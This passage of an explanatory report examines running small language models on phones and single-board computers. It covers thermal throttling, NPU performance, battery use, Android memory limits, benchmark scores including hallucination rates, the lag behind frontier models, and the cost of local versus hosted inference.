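Better data on ordinary phones may come from MLPerf Mobile, a free benchmark app. In June 2026 MLCommons (2026) added tests with Llama 3.2 1B and 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, which can run on the CPU of any Android phone with enough memory.

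### How heat slows a phone down

A phone's chip turns the power it draws into heat, and most phones have no fan to remove it. When the phone gets too hot, it lowers the chip's frequency (thermal throttling), which reduces both heat and speed.

Tummalapalli and colleagues used Qwen2.5 1.5B on two phones to generate the same long essay 20 times in a row, with one second between runs, in a room at about 22 °C. On the iPhone 16 Pro, decode speed peaked at 40.5 tokens per second and averaged 36.8 over the first two runs, which together took about 45 seconds. It averaged 25.0 from the third run to the sixteenth and settled at 23.7 in the last four, so most of the slowdown came within the first minute or two. Prefill also slowed, from 1,028 tokens per second at its fastest to 506 at its slowest.

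The Galaxy S24 Ultra started much slower. Its decode speed peaked at 12.2 tokens per second and averaged 10.4 from the eighth run on, a loss of 15%. The last run was the slowest, at 9.6. The researchers had tuned the phone for the test, so this result may not reflect better heat management. They kept the screen off and limited how much of the prompt the GPU processed at once, because in earlier runs with fewer restrictions the operating system had forced the GPU to its lowest frequency.

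The Samsung's prefill phase was also faulty, taking 91 seconds for a prompt of about 275 tokens. Tummalapalli and colleagues attribute this to splitting the prompt into chunks of 128 tokens. That can hardly explain all of the delay, since the phone could have processed the prompt one token at a time, at its decode speed, in about 25 seconds. With the same model, runtime and chip, Cai and colleagues measured a prefill speed of 142 tokens per second. At that speed, the prompt would take about 2 seconds. The phone spent 60% of the test on this faulty step, so the test doesn't show how much the phone would slow down if it generated text continuously.

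Majima, an iPhone developer, ran Gemma 4 E2B on an iPhone 17 Pro for 10 minutes without the extra cooling that Liquid AI used. In *iPhone on-device LLM*, Majima compared two runtimes that use the GPU with one that uses the Neural Engine, Apple's NPU.

| Phone and model | Runtime and processor | Decode at its fastest | Settled decode speed | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro, Qwen2.5 1.5B | MLX, GPU | 40.5 tokens/s | 23.7 tokens/s | 58% |
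| Galaxy S24 Ultra, Qwen2.5 1.5B | MLC-LLM, GPU | 12.2 tokens/s | 10.4 tokens/s | 85% |
| iPhone 17 Pro, Gemma 4 E2B | LiteRT-LM, GPU | 56 tokens/s | 27 tokens/s | 48% |
| iPhone 17 Pro, Gemma 4 E2B | MLX, GPU | 48 tokens/s | 18 tokens/s | 38% |
| iPhone 17 Pro, Gemma 4 E2B | Core ML, Neural Engine | 33 tokens/s | 22 tokens/s | 67% |

With MLX, the phone lost 10% of its speed after 5 seconds and 25% after 35 seconds. On the Neural Engine, it took 93 seconds to lose 10%. Majima attributes the difference to power use. On a Mac, the Neural Engine version drew 12.7 W and the GPU versions almost 25 W. After 10 minutes, LiteRT-LM on the GPU was still faster than the Neural Engine, although the post's title calls the Neural Engine the winner of "the marathon".

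Throttling matters little for a chat, because 18 tokens per second is still about three times reading speed, but it matters much more for long reasoning. Artificial Analysis estimates that an answer of 64,000 tokens would take about 20 minutes on the iPhone 17 Pro at 55 tokens per second. That speed comes from a cooled phone, and at half the speed the answer would take about 40 minutes.

A phone can generate more text before it overheats if it runs the model more slowly from the start. *EnerInfer* (2026) tested this with Qwen2.5 1.5B on a device whose shell was already at 37 °C. At the default settings, the device generated 690 tokens in 40 seconds before reaching the temperature limit. With lower NPU and memory frequencies, it ran 37% slower but generated 1,784 tokens in 165 seconds, more than two and a half times as many.

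Short breaks help only briefly. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) measured an iPhone's recovery after an hour of training a model had more than halved its speed. The phone regained half of the lost speed within four minutes and 95% within six. When it rested for two minutes after every ten minutes of work, it returned to the slow speed within minutes of restarting. Inference loads the chip differently from training, so the times may differ somewhat.

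The settled speed therefore matters most for an assistant that is always on. Someone who asks a question every half hour gets the fast speed each time, but software that reads every incoming message or works through a long task gives the phone no time to cool. An agent generating 20,000 tokens on an iPhone 16 Pro would take 8 minutes at the phone's fastest speed and 14 minutes at its settled speed.

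Hot weather makes phones more likely to overheat. Apple's *If your iPhone or iPad gets too hot or too cold* gives a range of 0 to 35 °C for using an iPhone, which may change its behaviour at the extremes to control its temperature. A phone in the sun may therefore perform worse than one tested in a laboratory at 22 °C.

Long sessions can also fail for reasons other than heat. *HybridInfer* (2026) reports 14 to 20 tokens per second on a cool Android phone with MLC-LLM, the runtime used in the S24 Ultra test. In sustained use, the GPU software began to fail, especially on long prompts. The same failures occurred on a cool phone, so better cooling alone would not prevent them.

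### What the NPU speeds up

Flagship phone chips contain an NPU as well as a CPU and a GPU. Cai and colleagues compared all three on four phones with Snapdragon chips from 2023 to 2025, using several runtimes, including GENIE, which Qualcomm makes for its own chips. The phones were cool at the start of each test and did not throttle. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 1.5B at 4 bits per weight on a OnePlus 15, with 256 tokens in each phase.

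| Processor | Runtime | Prefill | Decode | Chip's energy use in decode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | llama.cpp | 300 tokens/s | 55.7 tokens/s | 0.10 J per token |
| GPU | llama.cpp | 755 tokens/s | 50.3 tokens/s | 0.14 J per token |
| NPU | GENIE | 1,464 tokens/s | 23.0 tokens/s | 0.32 J per token |
| NPU | llama.cpp | 115 tokens/s | 33.3 tokens/s | 0.16 J per token |

With Qualcomm's runtime, the NPU was by far the fastest at prefill and the slowest at decode. It has a unit that multiplies whole blocks of numbers at once, which prefill can keep busy but decode leaves mostly idle. In 8-bit arithmetic, this unit reached about 16 trillion operations per second on a 2024 chip, compared with 2.5 trillion for the GPU and less than 0.4 trillion for the CPU.

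Slower memory access also limits the NPU in decode. It read about 40 GB/s, while the CPU and GPU reached 57 to 60 GB/s. A better method of moving data could in theory nearly double the NPU's rate, but it is difficult to program. The NPU's software also has to reserve space for a long conversation in advance, so it does unnecessary work for every token while the conversation is still short.

At the speeds in the table, GENIE on the NPU processes each prompt token about 2.7 milliseconds faster than llama.cpp on the CPU, but generates each answer token about 26 milliseconds slower. It therefore finishes first only if the prompt is at least about ten times as long as the answer, as when a phone summarises a long article in a few sentences. For a 1,024-token prompt and a 256-token answer, the NPU would take about 12 seconds and the CPU about 8. Using the NPU for prefill and the CPU for decode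 would take just over 5 seconds, if the runtime could transfer the KV cache without delay.

A phone's GPU can be faster than its CPU in prefill but slower in decode. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) tested a very small model on a recent Snapdragon chip. The GPU ran at 3,403 tokens per second in prefill, compared with 930 on the CPU, but at 138 in decode, compared with 251 on the CPU.

Moving work between processors can cancel much of the speed gained from an NPU. Alibaba's runtime MNN uses the same Qualcomm software as GENIE to run on the NPU, but it runs each layer's attention step on the CPU. On the OnePlus 15, MNN reached 701 tokens per second in prefill, less than half of GENIE's speed. Cai and colleagues attribute most of the gap to moving data between the two processors and converting it between formats.

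Li and colleagues measured these overheads step by step in llama.cpp on a Snapdragon 8 Gen 3, a flagship phone chip from 2023. During decoding, the NPU did the main matrix calculations 1.55 to 1.67 times as fast as the CPU, but decoding overall was only 5 to 20% faster. For small operations, starting the NPU and getting the result back took 8 to 22 times as long as the calculation itself. The NPU also did not support the attention operation, so the CPU had to run it. Because the data had to be moved and rearranged, attention could take up to 1.5 times as long as when the whole model ran on the CPU.

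The NPU's slow prefill in the same tests probably comes from llama.cpp's code. Cai and colleagues found that llama.cpp didn't use the NPU's fast matrix unit, and a program that uses it can process prompts more than ten times as fast.

The two studies' decode results conflict. With Llama 3.2 3B in llama.cpp on the same type of chip, Li and colleagues found the NPU 14% faster than the CPU, while Cai and colleagues measured 3.9 tokens per second on the NPU and 17.1 on the CPU. The teams used different versions of llama.cpp and different prompt lengths, but neither paper explains a gap this large.

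An NPU can run a model much faster if the runtime rounds the model's intermediate results as well as its weights. For two Llama models in GENIE, this made both phases 2.2 to 2.6 times as fast and reduced energy use by more than half. But it also raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts real text, by 5 to 21%. A fast NPU result may therefore come from a worse version of the model.

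A good NPU helps only if the app can use it. The app in Sha's test could not use the NPU on any of the Android phones because each chip maker has its own NPU software. Liquid AI left NPUs out of its first results because none supported enough of the models.

### Battery drain

Generating the 20 essays, a total of 16,380 tokens, used 5% of the iPhone 16 Pro's battery. One percentage point was therefore enough for about 3,300 tokens, or 16 answers of 150 words. On the Galaxy S24 Ultra, generating 12,920 tokens used 7%, or one percentage point per 1,850 tokens or so. This includes the energy for the faulty prefill phase but none for the screen, which was off.

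Occasional questions therefore use little battery, but at the rate measured in its test of about 11 minutes, the iPhone would use roughly a quarter of its battery per hour of continuous use. Because the battery reading is in whole percentage points, the true rate could be a fifth higher or lower.

Larger models use more energy per token. On the OnePlus 15's CPU, Cai and colleagues measured 0.10 J per token during decode for Qwen2.5 1.5B and 0.44 J for Qwen2.5 7B. A typical large phone battery stores about 70,000 J, so 1% of the charge would cover about 7,000 tokens with the smaller model and 1,600 with the larger one. These figures count only the energy used by the chip, not by the screen and other parts of the phone.

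Mixture-of-experts models save energy as well as time. Ehsani and colleagues found that OLMoE-1B-7B, which has 6.9 billion weights in total, used about as much energy as ordinary models with 1 to 2 billion. Switching between two 4-bit formats made little difference to energy use, because the CPU had to do more work to unpack the one with smaller files.

NPUs don't always save energy. On the OnePlus 15, the NPU with GENIE used about a third as much energy per token as the CPU with llama.cpp during prefill, but more than three times as much during decode. In tests by Li and colleagues, moving all the layers of Llama 3.2 3B to the NPU increased battery drain by 22% with a prompt of about 320 tokens and by 51% with one of about 1,280.

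While the NPU works, the CPU repeatedly checks whether the NPU has finished. Cai and colleagues found that the CPU could account for up to 30% of the energy used. Adjusting how often it checks reduced the energy per token by 31 to 38%, usually with almost no loss of speed.

### Limits set by the operating system

An app can use only part of a phone's memory. The 9B models in Artificial Analysis' test peaked at 6.9 GB, which left little room for anything else. That peak is above the 6 GB limit PrismML gives for a 12 GB iPhone, so the limit is not fixed for every app.

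*Prioritizing Memory Efficiency* (Yuan, Pai and Lam, 2026) announced that Android 17 would start to limit each app's memory, based on the phone's total memory. For phones with 16 GB, the configuration in the Android Open Source Project's *Memory Limiter* lists one limit of 10 GB and three of 5 GB. If all of a model's memory counts towards the limit, LFM2.5-8B-A1B would be slightly too large for an app with a 5 GB limit, even on these expensive phones.

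Android Authority reports that an app that exceeds its limit may first slow down, and that Android can close it if it keeps using too much. It also reports that from February 2027, Google may make such apps less visible in its Play Store or refuse to publish them. These rules could hold back apps that bring their own open-weight model, but they probably matter less for built-in models such as Gemini Nano, because apps don't load their own copy.

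Phones also restrict what apps can do in the background. Ehsani and colleagues had to keep the screen on during their tests because Android lowers the CPU's frequency when the screen turns off. iOS normally suspends an app soon after the user switches to another one, which interrupts a long answer. Android can keep the model running if the developer sets it up as a background service. The Galaxy S24 Ultra generated its 20 essays this way, with the screen off, over about 50 minutes.

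## How good are the answers?

The best models that fit on a phone solve most high-school competition problems in mathematics and usually call the right tool for a simple request. But they store few facts, and many of the models guess when they lack the answer. They also rarely finish long tasks. Their top scores depend on long reasoning, which can take a phone many minutes.

### Five tests for phone-sized models

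Tests designed for the largest models are of little use for comparing small ones, because nearly all small models fail them. Artificial Analysis therefore chose five easier tests for the phone benchmark it launched in August 2026.

| Test | Task | A top score among phone-sized models |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL (640 tasks) | Choose and call the right tool, complete a task over several turns, or decline if no tool fits | 77% (Qwen3.5 9B, non-reasoning) |
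| IFBench (294 prompts) | Follow exact instructions, such as a word count | 59% (LFM2.5-2.6B) |
| AA-Omniscience (6,000 questions) | Recall facts from 42 topics, and decline rather than guess | 15% correct (Ornith-1.0-9B) |
| GPQA Diamond (198 questions) | Answer graduate-level science questions with four options | 79% (Qwen3.5 9B, non-reasoning) |
| MATH-500 (500 problems) | Solve high-school competition problems | 96% (Nanbeige4.2-3B, in third place) |

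A model's overall score is the average of the five tests. According to Artificial Analysis' *Mobile Device Benchmark Set Methodology*, a response passes IFBench only if it follows every instruction in the prompt, so even LFM2.5-2.6B failed four prompts in ten. Random guessing would score 25% on GPQA Diamond.

Artificial Analysis used the same compressed files as in the speed tests, so the scores include any loss from quantization. They also depend on the runtime software, because a tool call it can't execute counts as a failure. The prompt, reasoning and answer together had to fit into 16,000 tokens, and a model that reached the limit before its final answer got no credit. Artificial Analysis calls this limit lenient, since phones often allow fewer than 4,000 tokens in practice.

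Nanbeige4.2-3B and LFM2.5-2.6B tied for first place with 63 points out of 100. Ornith-1.0-9B scored 62 and Qwen3.5 9B scored 61 in reasoning mode, although both have about three times as many weights as the winners. The token limit is part of the reason these larger models didn't score higher, since Qwen3.5 9B hit it in 29% of its responses. Qwen3.5 9B also generated 14 times as many tokens as Gemma 4 E4B, which scored within two points of it. Two much smaller models, MiniCPM5-1B and LFM2.5-230M, scored 45 and 27.

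Of the two winners, Nanbeige4.2-3B does well at almost everything except declining questions it can't answer. LFM2.5-2.6B ranks so high because it often declines such questions. Without AA-Omniscience, Nanbeige4.2-3B and both 9B models would rank above LFM2.5-2.6B.

### What a phone can answer in one minute

Nanbeige4.2-3B would need 19 minutes to use up 16,000 tokens on an iPhone 17 Pro, at 14 tokens per second, and few people will wait that long. Artificial Analysis also calculated how the models would score if each answer, including the reasoning, had to end after 60 seconds of decoding on that phone.

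| Model | 64,000-token limit | 16,000-token limit | One minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-8B-A1B | – | 58 | **47** |
| LFM2-2.6B-Exp | – | – | 45 |
| Gemma 4 E4B (non-reasoning) | – | – | 44 |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 64 | **63** | 38 |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 65 | **63** | 18 |
| Qwen3.5 9B (reasoning) | 64 | 61 | 14 |
| Ling 3.0 Tiny | **66** | 59 | – |

In one minute, Nanbeige4.2-3B generates only about 850 tokens, so it rarely finishes its reasoning. LFM2.5-8B-A1B takes the lead because it is a mixture-of-experts model and decodes much faster. Gemma 4 E4B does well because in this mode it answers without reasoning first.

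Artificial Analysis uses the 16,000-token limit for its main ranking but suggests that a one-minute limit may be closer to what phone users will accept. A top model in the main ranking could be one of the worst for someone who wants quick answers. The 64,000-token limit is mostly theoretical, because a context that long doesn't fit in a phone's memory.

The one-minute scores would probably be lower in everyday use, because the calculation leaves out prefill time and the speeds come from a cooled phone. Liquid AI, which measured the speeds, also makes the top two models. On a Raspberry Pi 5, Gemma 4 E2B generates only about 540 tokens in one minute.

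### Why small models know so little

Ornith-1.0-9B answered only 15% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly, though that was the highest score of any phone-sized model in the test. The best result that Artificial Analysis lists for any model is 67%, by Claude Fable 5.1. The questions test precise knowledge of subjects such as law, health and software engineering, so a small model will do better on common facts.

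A model stores facts in the same weights as grammar, arithmetic and everything else it has learned. A 2.6B model at 4.5 bits per weight has only about 1.5 GB for all of this. Training favours whatever helps to predict many different texts. When space is short, the model therefore tends to learn rules of grammar, which help in almost every sentence, and lose facts such as a minor composer's birth year, which help in only a handful of documents.

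This also helps explain why a 3B model can do well in mathematics. A limited number of methods solve most competition problems, and the model can apply them to problems it has never seen. It cannot work out a fact such as a composer's birth year this way.

### Guessing and declining

A model that doesn't know something can still admit it. Artificial Analysis measures this with the hallucination rate:

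**hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ all questions the model did not answer correctly**

Of every 1,000 questions it fails to answer correctly, LFM2.5-2.6B gives a wrong answer to about 210 and declines or only partly answers the rest. Nanbeige4.2-3B gives about 670 wrong answers per 1,000 such questions, and Qwen3.5 9B gives about 760 in one of its two modes and 990 in the other.

A model's size has little to do with its hallucination rate. MiniCPM5-1B has only about a billion weights, and its rate of 1% is the lowest that Artificial Analysis lists for any model. Large models can do much worse. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, reports that GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81%, even though it shared the highest accuracy at the time, 39%. The lowest hallucination rate then was 28%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku, according to Artificial Analysis (2025).

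The phone benchmark gives models a lot of credit for declining to answer. Half of the AA-Omniscience score comes from correct answers and half from not hallucinating. A model that declined all 6,000 questions would score 50, while one that answered 15% correctly and guessed the rest wrongly would score 7.5. That difference changes the overall average by 8.5 points, far more than the gap between first and fourth place. The weighting makes sense for an assistant that people need to trust, but a model that declines nearly every question is not much help.

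### What looking things up can repair

An app can make up for gaps in a model's knowledge by searching a downloaded encyclopedia, the user's own files or the web for a relevant passage and adding it to the prompt. The model then only has to answer from that passage.

When a model searches for text to help it answer, a passage of 1,000 tokens can add less than a second to the response time on a flagship phone, but about 10 seconds on a Raspberry Pi 5. A few such passages would fill a context window of 4,000 tokens. Searching also doesn't correct faulty reasoning, and the model may misread the passages.

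A model that triggers its own searches has to detect when it lacks the answer. *AA-Omniscience* suggests that models with little knowledge but a low hallucination rate may be particularly suitable for this. If a model nearly always guesses, it is safer for the app to search before every answer.

### A million questions on a desktop computer

*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) used about a million queries to estimate how many of the questions people now send to data centres could be answered by a local model. The researchers work at Stanford University and Together AI, a company that runs models in the cloud.

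The study's local machine was a Mac Studio, a desktop computer with Apple's M4 Max chip. Its memory bandwidth of 546 GB/s is about seven times that of a flagship phone. The strongest local model tested, gpt-oss-120b, takes up about 60 GB at 4 bits per weight, several times the total memory of any phone.

Half of the queries were prompts people had sent to ChatGPT. The other half were reasoning questions in subjects such as mathematics and physics, plus 38,500 questions from two sets of difficult exams. Every query was a single question with no follow-up.

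A language model judged the answers. For the reasoning and exam questions, the judge compared them with the reference answers in the question sets. The ChatGPT prompts had no reference answers, so the judge compared each response with one from Qwen3 235B, a much larger open-weight model. A local model's response to these prompts counted as a success if it was at least as good as Qwen's, even if both were wrong.

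| Model | Queries answered successfully |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 49.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 60.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | **71.3%** |
| At least one of the local models | **88.7%** |

The paper's headline claim that local models can answer 88.7% of the queries counts a query as answered if any of the local models succeeded. No user would get that result, because it would require software that always chose the right model in advance.

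Using many models also produces more lucky guesses. MMLU Pro, one of the exam sets, has ten options per question. If ten models guessed independently and at random, at least one would be right 65% of the time. Luck may help explain why the local models, taken together, beat a smaller group of frontier models on three of the four sets of queries.

For someone who uses a single model, 71.3% is the better figure. Qwen3 4B, whose result is more relevant to phones, answered about half of the queries, though newer models of that size would probably do better. Progress has been fast, with the best local model answering 23.2% of queries in 2023 and 48.7% in 2024.

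Success also depended on the subject. Local models answered more than 90% of queries about the arts and media, but only 68% of those about architecture and engineering (60.1% in another passage of the paper). It is less clear whether they handle everyday chat better than reasoning. In one passage, the figures for the best local model are 88.9% on the ChatGPT prompts and 64.9% on the reasoning questions, but in another, the figures for local models are 78.2% and 80.9%.

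### Accuracy per watt

Saad-Falcon and colleagues define "intelligence per watt" as the share of queries a model answers successfully, divided by the chip's average power draw. With the same Qwen3 models, Nvidia's B200, a data-centre chip, scored 1.4 times as high as the M4 Max on this measure. SambaNova's SN40L, another data-centre chip, scored 1.78 times as high as the M4 Max with Qwen3 32B.

The gap was wider when measured as accuracy divided by energy used per query, which also takes speed into account. By this measure, the B200 was 1.6 to 2.3 times as efficient as the M4 Max, and the SN40L was about 6.5 to 7.4 times as efficient as the M4 Max.

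The figure of 1.4 is hard to believe. The paper gives each model the same accuracy on both chips, so the ratio means that the M4 Max drew 1.4 times as much power as the B200. Dividing the published accuracy by the accuracy per watt gives about 350 W for the M4 Max and 250 W for the B200. But the paper says its machines drew 145 to 1,000 W, and the lowest figure is almost certainly for the Mac. If the Mac drew 145 W or less, it had the higher accuracy per watt.

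The test also put the data-centre chips at a disadvantage, because each chip handled one query at a time, whereas providers normally batch requests. The study therefore doesn't show whether a Mac or a data centre uses less energy per answer in practice.

### Sending only the hard questions to a data centre

A user can combine local and hosted models with a router, software that sends easy queries to a small local model and hard ones to a large hosted model. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated this for one day's traffic of 80.2 million queries. The router could send each query to one of four local models on M4 Max machines, the largest of them gpt-oss-20b, or to Qwen3 235B in a data centre. The table shows the savings compared with sending everything to Qwen3 235B.

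| Router | Energy saved | Computation saved | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 80.4% | 77.3% | 73.8% |
| Right 80% of the time | 64.3% | 61.8% | 59.0% |
| Right 60% of the time | 48.4% | 46.7% | 44.5% |

According to the paper, a router that is right 80% of the time achieves these savings without making the answers worse. This is because the simulation sends a query to the large model whenever the router fails to identify a suitable local one, so the router's mistakes only waste energy. A real router would also sometimes send a hard question to a small model, and the user might not notice that the answer was wrong.

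The energy savings come largely from using smaller models, and a provider could use those too. If the paper's efficiency figures are right, running the same small models on a B200 would save even more energy.

### How far local models trail the frontier

Another way to judge local models is by how far they lag behind the best models in the world. In 2025, the research group Epoch AI found that models that fit on a single gaming graphics card matched the best models of **6 to 12 months** earlier. The card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, has 32 GB of memory, enough for a model of about 40 billion parameters at 4 bits per weight.

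The lag was 6.3 months on Artificial Analysis' general index, a little over 7 months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to optimise small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The longer lag on LM Arena fits this warning, since its users ask their own questions.

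The gap is smaller for open-weight models of any size. Epoch AI estimates that it averaged four months between January and May 2026, counting an open model as caught up once the closed model is no longer significantly better. If the open model has to score strictly higher, the gap is six months.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared the leading models on 3 December. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

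These figures probably understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?* finds open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, which developers cannot prepare for as easily. Companies with closed models also don't release all of their best models. A higher score doesn't always mean a more useful model, either. The analysts Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Kimi K3 could outscore Claude Fable 5 on their own selection of tests, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work.

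This doesn't mean that a phone is only a few months behind, because Amazon Ergo is too large to fit in a phone's memory. Its 1.1 trillion weights would take up 550 GB at 4 bits each, about 45 times the memory of a 12 GB phone.

Limited evidence suggests that models running on phones lag leading models by **one and a half to two years**. In *Pocket Power*, the investor Tunguz (2026) estimates a lag of 23 months, based on one pair of models: Google's Gemma 4 E4B matched GPT-4o from May 2024.

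The GPQA Diamond scores give a similar result. Qwen3.5 9B scored 79% in the phone benchmark of August 2026, a score that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached 18 months earlier, in February 2025, according to Epoch AI's data. Nanbeige4.2-3B scored 67%, which frontier models had passed about 20 months earlier, in late 2024. The comparison is rough because the models ran under different conditions and Qwen3.5 9B needs most of a phone's memory.

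Models that run on phones are further behind in factual knowledge. Ornith-1.0-9B scored 15% in August 2026, less than half the best score from November 2025.

### Long tasks

The largest open-weight models are also close to the frontier on agent tasks, which often require tools such as a web browser or a command line. Cloutier and colleagues found that open models took 4.8 months to overtake Claude Opus 4.5 on such tasks and 6 months to overtake GPT-5.2. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks a model can complete.

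According to Artificial Analysis, phone-sized models rarely finish the long, multi-step tasks in GDPval-AA v2 and Terminal-Bench v2.1, and they score close to zero on both benchmarks.

One reason is that errors add up. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it completes 36% of tasks with 20 steps. At 99% per step, it completes 82%. Small models are less reliable than that even on short tasks, and the best of them failed 23% of the BFCL tasks.

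A long task also soon fills the context window, which on phones is often limited to a few thousand tokens. Tool descriptions, the results of earlier steps and the model's own reasoning all take up space in it. The app can delete or summarise earlier steps, but the model may then lose information it needs later.

Short tasks, such as setting a timer or turning a spoken request into a calendar entry, are more realistic. They need only one or two tool calls, and the user can see at once whether the result is right.

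## When is local inference cheaper than a hosted model?

Even when a small model is good enough for the task, someone who asks a few questions a day will rarely save money by buying a Raspberry Pi to run it, because the board will sit idle most of the time. Running a model on a phone the user already owns costs almost nothing extra. A dedicated machine saves money only if it is busy for a good part of the day and replaces a hosted model priced in dollars rather than cents per million tokens.

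### What a million tokens costs at home

The owner of a local device pays for the hardware and the electricity, and spends time setting it up and maintaining it:

**cost per million tokens = (hardware price + value of the owner's time) ÷ millions of tokens over the device's life + kWh per million tokens × electricity price**

An 8 GB Raspberry Pi 5, officially priced at $175, decodes 9 tokens per second when running Gemma 4 E2B. If it generates text continuously for three years, it produces about 850 million tokens, so the hardware costs $0.21 per million tokens. At 10 W, the board uses 0.31 kWh per million tokens, which adds 6 cents if electricity costs $0.20 per kWh.

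Few people can keep a Pi generating text day and night. The next table covers a Pi that generates less but stays switched on, drawing about 4 W when idle.

| Share of time spent writing | Tokens per day | Hardware, per million | Electricity, per million | Total, per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 780,000 | $0.21 | $0.06 | $0.27 |
| 10% | 78,000 | $2.06 | $0.28 | $2.34 |
| 1% | 7,800 | $21 | $2.50 | $23 |
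| 0.1% | 780 | $206 | $25 | $230 |

The last row is closest to ordinary personal use, since 780 tokens are about four answers of 150 words. At 1% use, the Pi uses about 40 times as much electricity while idle as it does generating text. The owner can switch it off between questions, but then has to wait for it to start and load the model.

These totals are too low for most buyers. The $175 covers only the board, without a power supply, cooler or memory card, and Renney and colleagues list the 8 GB Pi 5 at $222.75. The totals also exclude the owner's time. Two hours of setup at $20 an hour would add 5 cents per million tokens for a Pi that generates text continuously, but almost $5 for one that does so 1% of the time.

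Other boards can produce cheaper tokens if they are used enough. The table combines prices from Renney and colleagues' paper with decode speeds for Qwen2.5 1.5B, again assuming three years of continuous text generation.

| Device | Price | Decode | Hardware, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin Nano Super | $305 | 25 tokens/s (at 8 bits) | $0.13 |
| Raspberry Pi 5, 8 GB | $223 | 10 tokens/s | $0.24 |
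| M5Stack LLM module | $100 | 2.6 tokens/s (including the wait for the first token) | $0.41 |
| Raspberry Pi 5 with AI HAT+ 2 | $452 | 6.9 tokens/s | $0.69 |

The cheapest device produces some of the more expensive tokens because it is slow. Adding the AI HAT+ 2 doubles the price of a Pi and usually slows generation. It uses slightly less electricity per token, but at these speeds the savings would take more than a century of continuous generation to cover its price. This comparison excludes prefill, which the HAT speeds up.

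### The same questions sent to a host

Hosts charge by the token, usually more for output than for input. In 2025, models with a few billion weights typically cost around $0.05 per million tokens, though hosts' prices differed several-fold. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much stronger model from Anthropic, launched in October 2025 at $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. The comparisons below use the typical small-model price and Haiku 4.5's launch prices. The lower the hosted price, the more a local device has to be used to break even.

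Input tokens matter because prompts are often longer than answers. For an exchange with a 1,024-token prompt and a 256-token answer, the small hosted model costs $0.00006 and the stronger one $0.0023. A Pi 5 running Gemma 4 E2B takes 39 seconds for the same exchange. If it runs continuously for three years, it can complete about 2.4 million exchanges at about $0.00009 each, of which $0.00007 is for the board.

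Even a Pi running nonstop therefore costs about one and a half times as much as a hosted model of similar size, and would need about five years to break even. This result depends heavily on the hosted price. If the host charged more than about 7 cents per million tokens, the Pi would break even within three years.

Compared with the stronger model, the Pi breaks even at **about 80 exchanges a day**, or 50 minutes of computing, if it stays on for three years. Two hours of setup at $20 an hour would raise this to about 95. But the Pi's answers would often be worse, so this calculation applies only to tasks that the small model does well enough, such as sorting messages into categories.

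For a person who asks ten questions a day, three years of use would cost 70 cents with the small hosted model and $25 with the stronger one. The Pi would cost $175, plus about $20 for the electricity it uses while idle.

Someone who buys a Pi also pays for three years of computing in advance, so they benefit less than a customer who pays by the token if hosted prices fall. Islam and colleagues give a price of $36 per million tokens for GPT-4 in 2023 and $4 for GPT-4o in 2024. A host can also raise its prices, though.

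### A phone the user already owns

Someone who already owns the phone pays only the extra cost of running a language model on it. In the iPhone 16 Pro test described earlier, generating 16,380 tokens with Qwen2.5 1.5B used 5% of the battery. At that rate, a million tokens would take about three full charges, or roughly 0.05 kWh from the wall socket, which costs about one cent.

Battery wear costs far more than the electricity. Suppose a new battery costs $100 and lasts for 1,000 full charges. Each charge then costs 10 cents in wear, so a million tokens cost about **30 cents in wear**. This figure is rough because people often replace the phone before the battery wears out, while heat can make the battery age faster. *EnerInfer* cites a benchmark in which a phone could answer about 500 prompts per charge at full speed. The iPhone's rate is equivalent to about 1,600 answers of 150 words per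 charge, so wear per answer could be around three times as high on other phones or with larger models.

A 256-token answer costs about $0.00008 in wear and electricity on the iPhone, a little more than the whole exchange costs with the small hosted model. The difference is a few cents per thousand answers. The phone is cheaper than the stronger hosted model from the first question, provided the phone's answer is good enough.

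The user's waiting time can easily cost more than either. If that time is worth $20 an hour, one extra minute costs 33 cents, about as much as the battery wear from a million tokens. A short answer takes a few seconds on a recent iPhone, so the wait hardly matters. But 16,000 tokens of reasoning take about 11 minutes at the iPhone's settled speed, and a user who sits and waits for them would probably save money by paying for a hosted model.

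Someone who buys a better phone to run a larger model also has to recover the phone's extra cost. The cheapest Pixel 11 with 16 GB of memory costs $320 more than the cheapest one with 12 GB. The owner would have to replace about 127 hosted exchanges a day for three years to recover that difference at the stronger model's price.

### A business with many users

A business can keep a machine much busier than one person can, and it can batch requests. Nvidia's Jetson Orin generates 52.6 tokens per second with Llama 3.2 3B for one request and a total of 240.7 for a batch of eight. Suppose such a machine costs $2,000, draws 60 W and needs two hours of staff time a month at $50 an hour.

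| Cost over three years | |
|---|---|
| Machine | $2,000 |
| Electricity at $0.20 per kWh | $315 |
| Staff time | $3,600 |
| **Total** | **$5,915** |

If the machine runs continuously, a million tokens cost $1.19 when it handles one request at a time and $0.26 when it handles eight at once. Staff time makes up more than half of the cost, so a machine that is easier to maintain would save more than a cheaper one.

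The machine saves money if it replaces a hosted bill of more than **about $165 a month**. At the stronger model's price, that buys about 2,350 exchanges a day, roughly what 120 employees would use if each sent 20 requests. This volume is only about 3% of the tokens the machine can generate, but requests that all arrive at once would still have to queue.

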